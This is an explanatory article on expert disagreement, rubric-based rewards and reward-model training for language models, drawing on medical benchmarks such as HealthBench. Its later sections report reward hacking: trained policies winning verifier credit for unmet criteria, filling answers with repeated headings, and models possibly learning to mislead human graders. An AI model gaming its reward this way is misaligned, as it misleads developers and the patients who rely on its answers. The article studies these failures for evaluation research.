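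If the physicians agree on 91% of answers, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5, which is halfway from chance to perfect agreement. On a common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. If chance agreement was 50%, the OpenAI researchers who agreed on 73% of summary comparisons had a kappa of about 0.46.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of judges, and on a numerical scale it can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. Krippendorff advised against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67.

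For scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses:

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between judges + remaining variance)

Under a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 or more is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent. Suppose one psychiatrist scores three responses 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. They rank the responses identically, but the ICC is only 0.67 because one is a point more lenient. A reward model trained on preference pairs would get the same pairs from either psychiatrist's scores. The ICC also falls when the responses are all about equally good, because there is little variation for the judges to detect.

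### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. Four language models wrote the responses, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written each one. After a 90-minute session of practice and discussion, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a shared rubric that defined each score.

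Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor on every factor. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do, to 0.295 for active listening. Psychiatrists also struggle to agree about patients they have met. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of a diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

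Averaging several judges' scores makes the result more stable. With all factors pooled, reliability (ICC) was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three. If additional psychiatrists disagreed to the same extent, it would take a panel of nine to reach 0.75, or 32 for the boundaries factor alone. The paper argues that a larger panel can't resolve the disagreement. It would make the average more stable, but that doesn't make the average a sensible training target.

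The published figures only roughly support the paper's summary, which says that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. The average deviation between raters was 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thinking and 0.566 for self-harm, but 0.602 for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. ADHD had the lowest figure, 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably real but small, at about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

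In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different priorities. The most lenient looked first for anything that could hurt someone and passed most responses that avoided it. The second cared most about whether a person would stay in the conversation and seek help, and so considered a safe but cold response a failure. The strictest stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another, and that a chatbot can't know who is reading.

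These priorities led to conflicting scores on boundaries. The strictest psychiatrist gave high marks only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so 332 of the 360 responses received a 2. The most lenient gave scores of 3, 4 and 5, and required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Alpha for this factor was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as one rater scoring high when the others scored low, but a constant difference in strictness is enough to produce it. If one psychiatrist gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither had ranked any response above another.

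### Philosophy or wording?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that more discussion would only pressure someone into giving theirs up. The interviews make this plausible, but the psychiatrists may have constructed their philosophies afterwards to explain their scores. Only one psychiatrist held each philosophy, so its effect on the scores can't be separated from that person's other traits. None of them rated the same response twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently.

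The paper also contradicts itself about the harm scores. It says that the strictest psychiatrist saw the most potential harm, which would fit a consistent outlook, but also that 5 is the best score on every factor, which would mean the same psychiatrist saw the least. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the profession, and Jafari and colleagues claim only to have shown that such disagreement exists.

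Some of the disagreement looks like a gap in the rubric. A one-sentence rule could settle whether a response must state outright that it comes from an AI. All three psychiatrists could then apply that rule, even if they disagreed with it.

Work on VERA-MH, a safety test for how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, suggests that clinicians can agree in their ratings when the questions are specific enough. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that, with an early version, clinicians' ratings matched 48% of the time on how well a chatbot detected risk and 36% of the time on whether it took appropriate action. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a later form with 30 separately defined items. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports that trained clinicians using the test's rubric reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The early figures are not corrected for chance,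 and correcting them would lower them. The training and the conversations may also have changed, so the more specific questions may not explain all of the improvement.

### Which questions produce agreement?

Physicians agree fairly well about facts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians independently mark five language models' answers to 200 medical questions as correct or incorrect. The physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard. They could see a reference answer, which probably helped them agree. They could also abstain, and did so more often on hard questions, so the agreement figures leave out some of the most difficult judgements.

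In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians assess 300 answers to real patients' questions, with three physicians per answer. The physicians judged correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks, sometimes for the whole answer and sometimes sentence by sentence.

Outside medicine, experienced professionals compared work products such as reports and spreadsheets for *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each comparison took over an hour on average. The professionals were not told which product came from a person and which from a model, though style sometimes revealed it.

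| What the experts judged | Study | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence is medically correct | Bologna and colleagues | Randolph's kappa | about 0.9 |
| Whether a whole answer is correct | Bologna and colleagues | Randolph's kappa | 0.74 |
| Whether a whole answer is relevant | Bologna and colleagues | Randolph's kappa | 0.71 |
| Whether a sentence is relevant | Bologna and colleagues | Randolph's kappa | about 0.3 |
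| Whether a whole answer communicates risks | Bologna and colleagues | Randolph's kappa | 0.24 |
| Whether an answer is correct, with a reference shown | Philipp and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | 0.61 |
| How difficult a question is | Philipp and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.21 |
| Which work product is better | Patwardhan and colleagues | Uncorrected agreement | 71% |

The measures differ, so the figures are only loosely comparable. Randolph's kappa assumes that judges guessing at random would use every category equally often. If two physicians each labeled a random 95% of sentences correct, Cohen's kappa would be 0, but Randolph's would be 0.81. Some of the agreement on single sentences may therefore reflect how rarely the physicians found an error.

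GDPval's 71% agreement looks high because it isn't corrected for chance. A tie against a win counts as half an agreement, so graders guessing independently would score at least 50%, and the corrected figure is about 0.42 at most. That is close to the researchers' agreement on summaries, even though GDPval's graders spent over an hour on each comparison. Raw agreement was similar among experts who rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped improve those replies, and The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) puts agreement among those who rated them at 71% to 77%.

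Experts agree most when they can check a claim against established knowledge, and less when they have to supply something the text leaves out. A physician judging whether an answer communicates the risks must first decide which risks deserve a mention. The difficulty of a question may depend on the physician's specialty. One psychiatrist told Jafari and colleagues that rating a response meant imagining the patient who would receive it, and that another rater might imagine a different patient.

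Breaking a judgement into smaller parts helps experts agree only when each part can be judged on its own. An expert can tell that a statement about a drug is false without reading the rest of the answer, but needs the rest to tell whether the statement is relevant. The professionals in GDPval had to weigh accuracy, completeness, structure and appearance in a single choice, so two of them could agree about every fault and still prefer different work products.

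### What averaging does

Suppose one expert rates responses A, B and C at 5, 2 and 3.6, and another rates them at 2, 5 and 3.6. The averages are 3.5, 3.5 and 3.6. A reward model trained on these averages would score C highest, although neither expert ranked it first.

C may still be the best choice. If A and B are condolence letters in different styles, and the developers don't know which style the recipient prefers, C is decent either way, while A and B each risk a 2. But C's average is only a tenth of a point higher. If both experts had given C a 3.4, it would have come last, even though neither expert's ranking would have changed. Averaging also assumes that a 5 from one expert means as much as a 5 from the other. Pairwise choices avoid that assumption, but they don't favor C. The experts split one to one on every pair, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three responses the same reward.

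Averaging the scores makes no sense when one expert has missed something. If B recommends a dangerous dose that the second expert overlooked, the developers should correct that expert's 5 instead of averaging it with the 2.

Averaging experts' ratings can also produce an incoherent standard when each expert's approach works only as a whole. Suppose one editor wants British spelling throughout and another wants American. Both kinds of spelling get middling average ratings. Unless the editors rated a text that mixed the two, the reward model gets no evidence that mixing them is worse than using either one throughout. Jafari and colleagues fear a clinical version of this, in which a policy blends different approaches into a midpoint that no psychiatrist would practise. They did not train a model on the ratings, so this remains a prediction.

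Averaging scores can also remove most of an expert's influence without anyone noticing. The strictest psychiatrist, who cared most about boundaries, gave 92% of responses the same score for them, which adds the same amount to nearly every average. The other two psychiatrists therefore almost entirely determine which responses earn higher rewards.

### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can train a separate reward model for each expert or school of thought. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, then giving more weight to those whose approach suits the product, such as a crisis line. No approach is the obvious choice for a general chatbot, so its developers need a rule for combining the models. One cautious rule is to use the lowest score any expert's model gives. In the example above, A and B would each get 2 and C, the compromise, would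 get 3.6. C wins clearly because neither expert thinks it is bad.

The drawback of separate models is that each learns from only one expert's or one school's labels. The evidence that they help also comes from users, not experts. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, cite work by Poddar and colleagues, whose reward models learned to distinguish users with different preferences and outperformed existing approaches by 10% to 25%.

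A single model can instead predict how widely judges will differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) represented each response's reward as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. To predict the verdicts on a pair, their model calculates the probability that the difference between the two rewards falls within each of several ranges. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the curves until the predicted share of each verdict matches the share among annotators.

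Zhang and colleagues found that the reward gaps in an ordinary reward model were no guide to disagreement, although a split should in principle produce a small gap. They tested how well models separated strongly contested pairs from agreed ones, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458. The model with spreads did modestly better, at 0.615, and predicted individual preferences equally well. Most of the disagreements were about matters such as length, format and ambiguous requests. Ordinary models may be overconfident about such pairs because differences in length and format are easy to detect. The annotators were a general group, so experts' disagreements could be harder or easier to predict.

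Developers can use a predicted spread to find responses that need a closer look, but it doesn't show who would object to them or why. Jafari and colleagues recommend sending contested cases to a human or having the system respond more cautiously. But which cases are contested may depend on how judges are asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students judge the same 720 exchanges in two ways, by scoring single responses and by choosing between pairs. Only about a quarter of the cases contested under one method were contested under the other. Each case had just two judges, so some of that difference is due to chance.

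The smallest change is to keep ordinary preference pairs but require a larger reward gap when judges agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, subtract a margin m inside the usual training penalty:

penalty = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m))]

With ten votes on a pair, the margin m is the distance of either response's vote count from five, divided by five. A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, a seven-to-three vote gives 0.4 and an even split gives 0. When the two rewards are equal, the training pressure to widen the gap is 0.73 for a unanimous pair and 0.5 for an evenly split one. The model therefore learns less strongly from a contested pair, but it still learns to give the response labelled as better a higher reward.

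Padmakumar and colleagues tested this on 150 pairs, for which three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On the kinds of data used in training, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates barely rose, from 0.734 to 0.749. On unfamiliar data it rose from 0.377 to 0.488, but that result comes from only 50 pairs, too few to measure either correlation precisely. The gain came mainly from questions with several acceptable answers, where a method for handling disagreement ought to help.

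The margins were calculated from the votes of a language model that answered ten times per pair, because collecting ten human votes on every pair would have cost too much. Ten samples from one model may imitate the variety of ordinary users reasonably well, but they are a doubtful substitute for psychiatrists with different views of what a chatbot should do. A panel of three real experts could also supply margins, but the same formula would give only two values, 1 for a unanimous vote and 1/3 for any split.

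## Can expert standards be written down as a reward?

Experts' votes can show that a response is contested, but not why. Developers therefore also ask experts to write their standards down as a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for marking a response. During training, a language model called the verifier checks whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward combines the results.

Developers can read a rubric to see what it rewards, but they have to test a reward model fitted to picks to discover whether it has learned to favour long responses. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that one attraction of rubrics is that they make the standard of quality explicit and open to audit. If a clinician objects to one criterion, the developers can change it without collecting new picks. They can also reuse a criterion such as "recommends emergency care when the symptoms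 call for it" across thousands of conversations, and the verifier can apply it to new responses with no expert present. But a rubric's wording can be ambiguous, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that this affects the training.

### How physicians wrote HealthBench

The best-known expert rubrics are in HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) adds that the work took 11 months. The physicians listed what a good response should contain or avoid, and gave each item between −10 and 10 points.

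*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to mark Google's AI search summaries on 3,474 questions. Of the 41,180 criteria, 85% were specific to one conversation, and the rest came from a small set of shared "consensus" criteria. About 30% described content to avoid.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a case in which a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and has falling blood pressure. A response earns 10 points for telling the clinician in its first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it fails to direct the clinician to emergency help.

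OpenAI checked how well GPT-4.1 applies the rubrics by asking physicians whether responses met the shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance, and their chance-corrected agreement was a little below 0.4. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians and agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

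Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks. The odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked necessary context or was ambiguously phrased, but genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Filling in the missing details might therefore improve agreement, though only slightly, since this factor explained about 3% of the variation.

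The check covers only the 34 shared criteria. It also measures whether judges apply a criterion the same way, so a bad criterion can score well if physicians agree on which responses meet it. When physicians reviewed a Japanese adaptation for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), about a third of the 67 problems they flagged came from the original criteria. These included duplicates, contradictions and doubtful medical claims. In one conversation, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screenings to have. Two criteria worth 7 points each reward advice on screening for other conditions and on general lifestyle, while four others in the same rubric penalise straying from the question.

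### Turning criteria into a number

In its simplest form, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that a response meets:

R(x, y) = Σ w_k s_k(x, y) / Σ w_k, summing over every criterion k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the verifier judges that response y to prompt x meets it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a heavy cold. A physician writes three criteria for grading answers: the response lists symptoms that need a doctor (weight 5), gives the correct maximum dose of paracetamol (3), and recommends rest and fluids (2). One answer does all three but adds that leftover antibiotics will clear up the cold, which is false because viruses cause colds. It scores 10/10, while an accurate answer that leaves out rest and fluids scores 8/10, so the reward favours the answer with the false claim.

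The physician can repair this rubric with a negative criterion, such as −4 for recommending antibiotics. Developers score negative criteria in different ways. HealthBench subtracts the penalty, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and sets any negative result to 0. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a formula that gives credit for avoiding the fault and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, a confirmed fault cancels the credit from the other criteria.

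| Treatment of the antibiotics claim | Answer with the false claim | Accurate answer | Blank answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative criterion | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Penalty subtracted | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Credit for avoiding it | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Veto | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Giving credit for avoidance adds the same 4 points to every answer before dividing, so it ranks answers to one prompt exactly as subtraction does, even though a blank answer earns 0.29. The rankings can differ when a total is negative, because HealthBench raises it to 0. The response to the haemophilia question mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't direct the clinician to emergency help. Its total was 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, which becomes 0. A response that did nothing right would also get 0, so a policy trained on this score would gain nothing by mentioning fluids.

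The response lost 20 points for the missing call for help because two criteria cover it. The annotators' instructions in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) forbid this kind of overlap. The overlap may be deliberate for emergencies, though, since a single HealthBench criterion can carry at most 10 points.

### Weights and compensation

A weighted sum lets a response make up for one failure with successes elsewhere. In the cold example, an answer that lists only the warning symptoms scores 0.5, and so does one that omits them but covers paracetamol, rest and fluids. For the main criterion to always count for more than the minor ones combined, its weight must exceed their total, so 6 would be enough but 5 is not. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall, and defines an essential one as something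 whose omission "invalidates the response". In a weighted sum, such an omission only lowers the score, so developers who mean the definition literally need a veto.

The choice of weights can decide which answer wins. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare two answers about how to reach a campus. One names two travel options and mentions the cost, while the other picks a single option and stays within 12 words. If each of the first answer's strengths has a weight of 0.35 and each of the second's has 0.15, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no transparent reason for weighting one point above another. The criticism is still fair, because readers can't tell why an item carries 7 points rather than 4.

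If the weights are left out and a model is asked to weigh the criteria, the model has to choose how to trade them off. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models a list showing which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. The instructions told the models to declare no winner when each response was better on something, and banned counting up the criteria. The models still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of such cases. Whenever a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, that response had won on more criteria. Models that reason before answering almost always followed the rule. But when the instructions didn't specify how to trade one criterion against another, even GPT-6.1-sol failed to disclose the assumption behind its choice in about 30% of cases.

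The wording of a criterion can also act as a hidden weight. HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark based on clinicians' chats, has many criteria that ask for "at least one of the following" and others that require "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split these into separate criteria that shared the original points, then regraded the same responses. Splitting the "at least one" items lowered scores by 8 to 16 points out of 100 on the affected conversations, and splitting the "all" items raised them by 19. The ranking of six models did not change. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the physicians may have meant what they wrote, since a patient might need only one of several equally good treatments. In that case, splitting the item would wrongly reward a response for listing them all.

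### Faults nobody listed

The physician in the cold example can add a criterion about antibiotics only after thinking of the mistake. The Arabic benchmark's instructions require criteria strict enough that any response that meets every positive one and triggers no negative one is actually good. This standard is sensible, but nobody can list every false statement a model might make.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this matters. A model that had not seen the rubric planted one error, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study, in each of a set of answers to medical questions. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, and in 80% of their reviews judged that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. A verifier then graded the original and altered versions with the benchmark's own rubric.

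The most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues report the share of cases where the original scored higher, counting each tie as half, so 0.5 means the rubric can't distinguish the versions. HealthBench reached only 0.599, and HealthBench Professional, which averages about two criteria per question, was close to 0.5. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, even though the clinicians agreed these were serious. The original answers weren't checked for errors, and planted errors may differ from those models make naturally. Still, the results show that the problem in the cold example is common in real rubrics.

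Criteria written for the particular question did better than shared ones, at 0.61 against 0.54, because they gave the verifier definite facts to check. But adding more criteria helps only up to a point. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared rubrics of different lengths and settled on 30 criteria per case, because short rubrics missed core content and long ones spread the marks across minor details.

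A separate fact-check can catch some of what a rubric misses. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties and had a model search for evidence for each claim. The model flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and without an independent check nobody knows how many of those flags were correct. If developers withheld the reward from every flagged answer, more than half of ordinary answers could lose it.

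### Do experts score by the standards they state?

Rubrics also depend on experts being able to put their standards into words. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents, rating each on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, market size, competitive advantage and whether it met a real need.

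After the scoring, each expert completed a questionnaire about their professional background, how they scored each dimension, and why they scored certain example proposals as they did. The researchers then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores. They used prompting with and without examples, fine-tuning, and model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's weights while trying to preserve its other knowledge. Only the editing experiments used the questionnaires.

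| Expert | Editing with background only | Change after adding stated criteria | Change after adding criteria and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 31.9% | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 23.3% | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 20.3% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 22.8% | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 28.2% | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 31.7% | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 34.4% | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 38.6% | −4.3 | −12.9 |

The percentages show how often the model exactly matched the expert's score, and the changes are in percentage points. Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Adding both the criteria and the experts' reasoning also lowered it for seven, by more on average.

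These drops involve few predictions. Expert C's percentages are all multiples of 1/43, which suggests that the 2.3-point fall was one prediction. By the same arithmetic, about eight fewer of Expert G's 60 predictions were correct after adding criteria, and one to three fewer were correct for each of the other five experts whose accuracy fell. The consistent direction is some evidence that the criteria didn't help, but the size of any harm is very uncertain.

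Some experts were much easier to imitate than others. Without examples or training, the model matched Expert A 33.8% of the time and Expert C 2.3%. Fine-tuning reached 45.9% for Expert D, the highest for any expert, while editing did slightly better than fine-tuning for several others. (The two methods may not have been evaluated on the same test, because Expert C's fine-tuning results are multiples of 1/55.) Showing the model even one proposal that an expert had scored helped more than the written standards did. The first such example raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%, and the best average, after six, was 25.4%. Average gains ranged from 2.5 to 8.0 points depending on the choice of example.

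Accuracy averaged between 33% and 36% on technical validity, market size and specificity, but 10% on competitive advantage, 6% on need and 4% on innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model does better when the proposal itself contains the evidence. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well. An expert usually has to look beyond a proposal to judge market size, and the paper elsewhere lists it among the dimensions that depend on outside knowledge.

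About three months later, the experts rescored some proposals. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight. Since no score changed by more than a point, the experts' standards may have been fairly stable even though their exact scores weren't.

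Exact matching is a harsh test for the same reason, since a model that scores every proposal one point higher than the expert does would get 0% despite ranking them all correctly.

### Tacit or rationalised?

Lin and colleagues offer two explanations for why the stated criteria didn't help. Expertise may be partly tacit, meaning experts respond to features they can't fully describe. Or the experts may have rationalised their scores afterwards, giving sensible reasons that had little to do with how they had scored.

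A true but incomplete account of someone's standards should help a little or make no difference, whereas a mistaken one could do harm. The fall in accuracy therefore fits rationalisation somewhat better than incompleteness. But the editing method may also be the cause. Researchers developed such methods mainly to change facts, and a small model may handle a long description of someone's standards poorly. Lin and colleagues didn't try putting the criteria in a prompt, which is closer to how a verifier uses a rubric, or adding unrelated text of the same length. Without those tests, we can't conclude from the experiment that the criteria themselves were at fault.

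*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a tacit component. Spangher and colleagues collected real selections, including prizes, editors' choices and readers' votes, from seven fields, and had language models search the texts for criteria that predicted which were selected. They then compared a predictor that used only those criteria and simple programs with one that also read the full text. The limited predictor captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Experts' rationalisations can't explain the remainder, because the criteria came from the selections rather than from the experts' accounts of them. Spangher and colleagues don't call the remainder tacit knowledge, because they have ruled out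 only some of the other explanations. They also found that expert curators' selections were easier to capture in words than readers' votes.

People probably also rationalise their choices. Pan and colleagues examined comparisons in which people marked two responses on several criteria and chose a favourite. When a person's own marks put one response ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, that person preferred the other in only 0.6% of cases. When the marks came from other people, the figure was 28.8%. People may interpret the criteria differently, but someone who already has a favourite may also mark it higher on every criterion, so that the marks justify the choice rather than lead to it.

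Experts may also work out their standards while marking. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but also had to grade outputs to discover their criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether these changing criteria become more accurate or merely fit the outputs the person has just read. Developers can find out by having experts revise a rubric on one batch of responses, then rank a fresh batch without looking at the rubric. A colleague would mark the fresh batch using only the rubric. If the colleague's marks rank the responses differently from the experts, the rubric leaves out something the experts care about or is too vague for someone else to apply.

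## What happens when a model is trained against expert criteria?

A rubric can rank existing responses well and still fail as a training reward, because training pushes the policy towards whatever meets the criteria most easily. To detect this, researchers need a second score that plays no part in training. Yang and colleagues recount in *Rubric Dropout* that Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this with ordinary reward models in 2023. They tracked a "gold" reward, which stood in for true quality, alongside the proxy reward. The gold reward rose at first, then declined as training continued.

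Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps they tested the policy on 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers against the physicians' rubrics. The policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. Stricter grading would explain why Claude's scores were lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

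The decline was small in medicine, where Claude's score averaged 28.2% late in training. In science, the score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then every science response hit the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Experts did not write the training rubrics in this experiment or the others below. The medical ones come from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models, and physicians' criteria appear only in the tests. One RubricHub rubric, about a common elbow injury in small children, requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two uses of each of two names for the injury. A physician probably would not write either criterion. These experiments show how training against written criteria can go wrong, but they are weaker evidence about criteria that experts wrote.

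### Credit for criteria the response does not meet

A rubric reward can fail because the verifier credits criteria that the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, measures these two failures separately.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained in medicine and in science, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same responses against the same rubrics, but their scores were not used in the reward.

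Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three judges reject, with each criterion counted by its weight:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

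| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, most of the new credit went to criteria that the judges agreed the response had not met. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters followed almost the same course in medicine, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest model. But part of the rise in mistaken credit, as a share of new credit, may come from how it is measured. Once a policy already gets credit for the criteria it can meet, the verifier's mistakes will make up more of the remaining new credit, even if the policy has become no better at causing them.

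The damage to the policy was also smaller than these rates suggest. With the weak verifier in medicine, the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper's text reports a quarter, but the figures in its table give a fifth.) The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Much of the training with the weak verifier therefore brought no improvement, and some of it lowered the scores slightly, but the policy still finished well above where it started.

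Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds. The rubric for treating a heavy cold can illustrate each:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The criterion asks for rest and fluids, and the response mentions only rest.
- **Treating something implied as stated (35%).** The criterion asks the response to explain why antibiotics won't help, and the response only advises against them.
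- **Matching too loosely (29%).** The criterion asks for the correct maximum dose of paracetamol, and the response discusses paracetamol in general.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions. The researchers conclude that the weaknesses are general to rubric verification, not specific to one model. That may be right, but the similar proportions could partly reflect how the mistakes were described and sorted. GPT-5.4, one of the three judges, wrote the description of every mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions.

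Marking everything with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal for when to stop training. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write responses, and compare how probable the policy finds each response with and without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)]

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy's ordinary answers come to resemble those it writes when given the rubric. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' score. The training verifier's score was still at or near its maximum when training ended, so it gave no warning. Developers can use the gap to tell when a policy has stopped learning from a rubric, but not to judge the quality of the rubric.

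The reference judges are also models, so the researchers checked them against medical experts on about 3,200 criterion-level judgements. The three judges had macro-F1 scores between 79.7 and 80.9. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Because the strong verifier agreed with experts about as well as the judges did, some of the 15% to 21% counted against it may be the judges' mistakes. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion reduces this risk, but models trained in similar ways can make the same error.

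People can also credit work that doesn't deserve it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer or computer program was correct. The paper reported that training on human feedback made the models more convincing without a matching improvement in their work. Rewarding true correctness raised correctness, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the explanations were unconvincing. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. Rewarding approval could still plausibly produce persuasive errors, but this experiment is now weak support for the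 idea.

### Judges with and without the rubric

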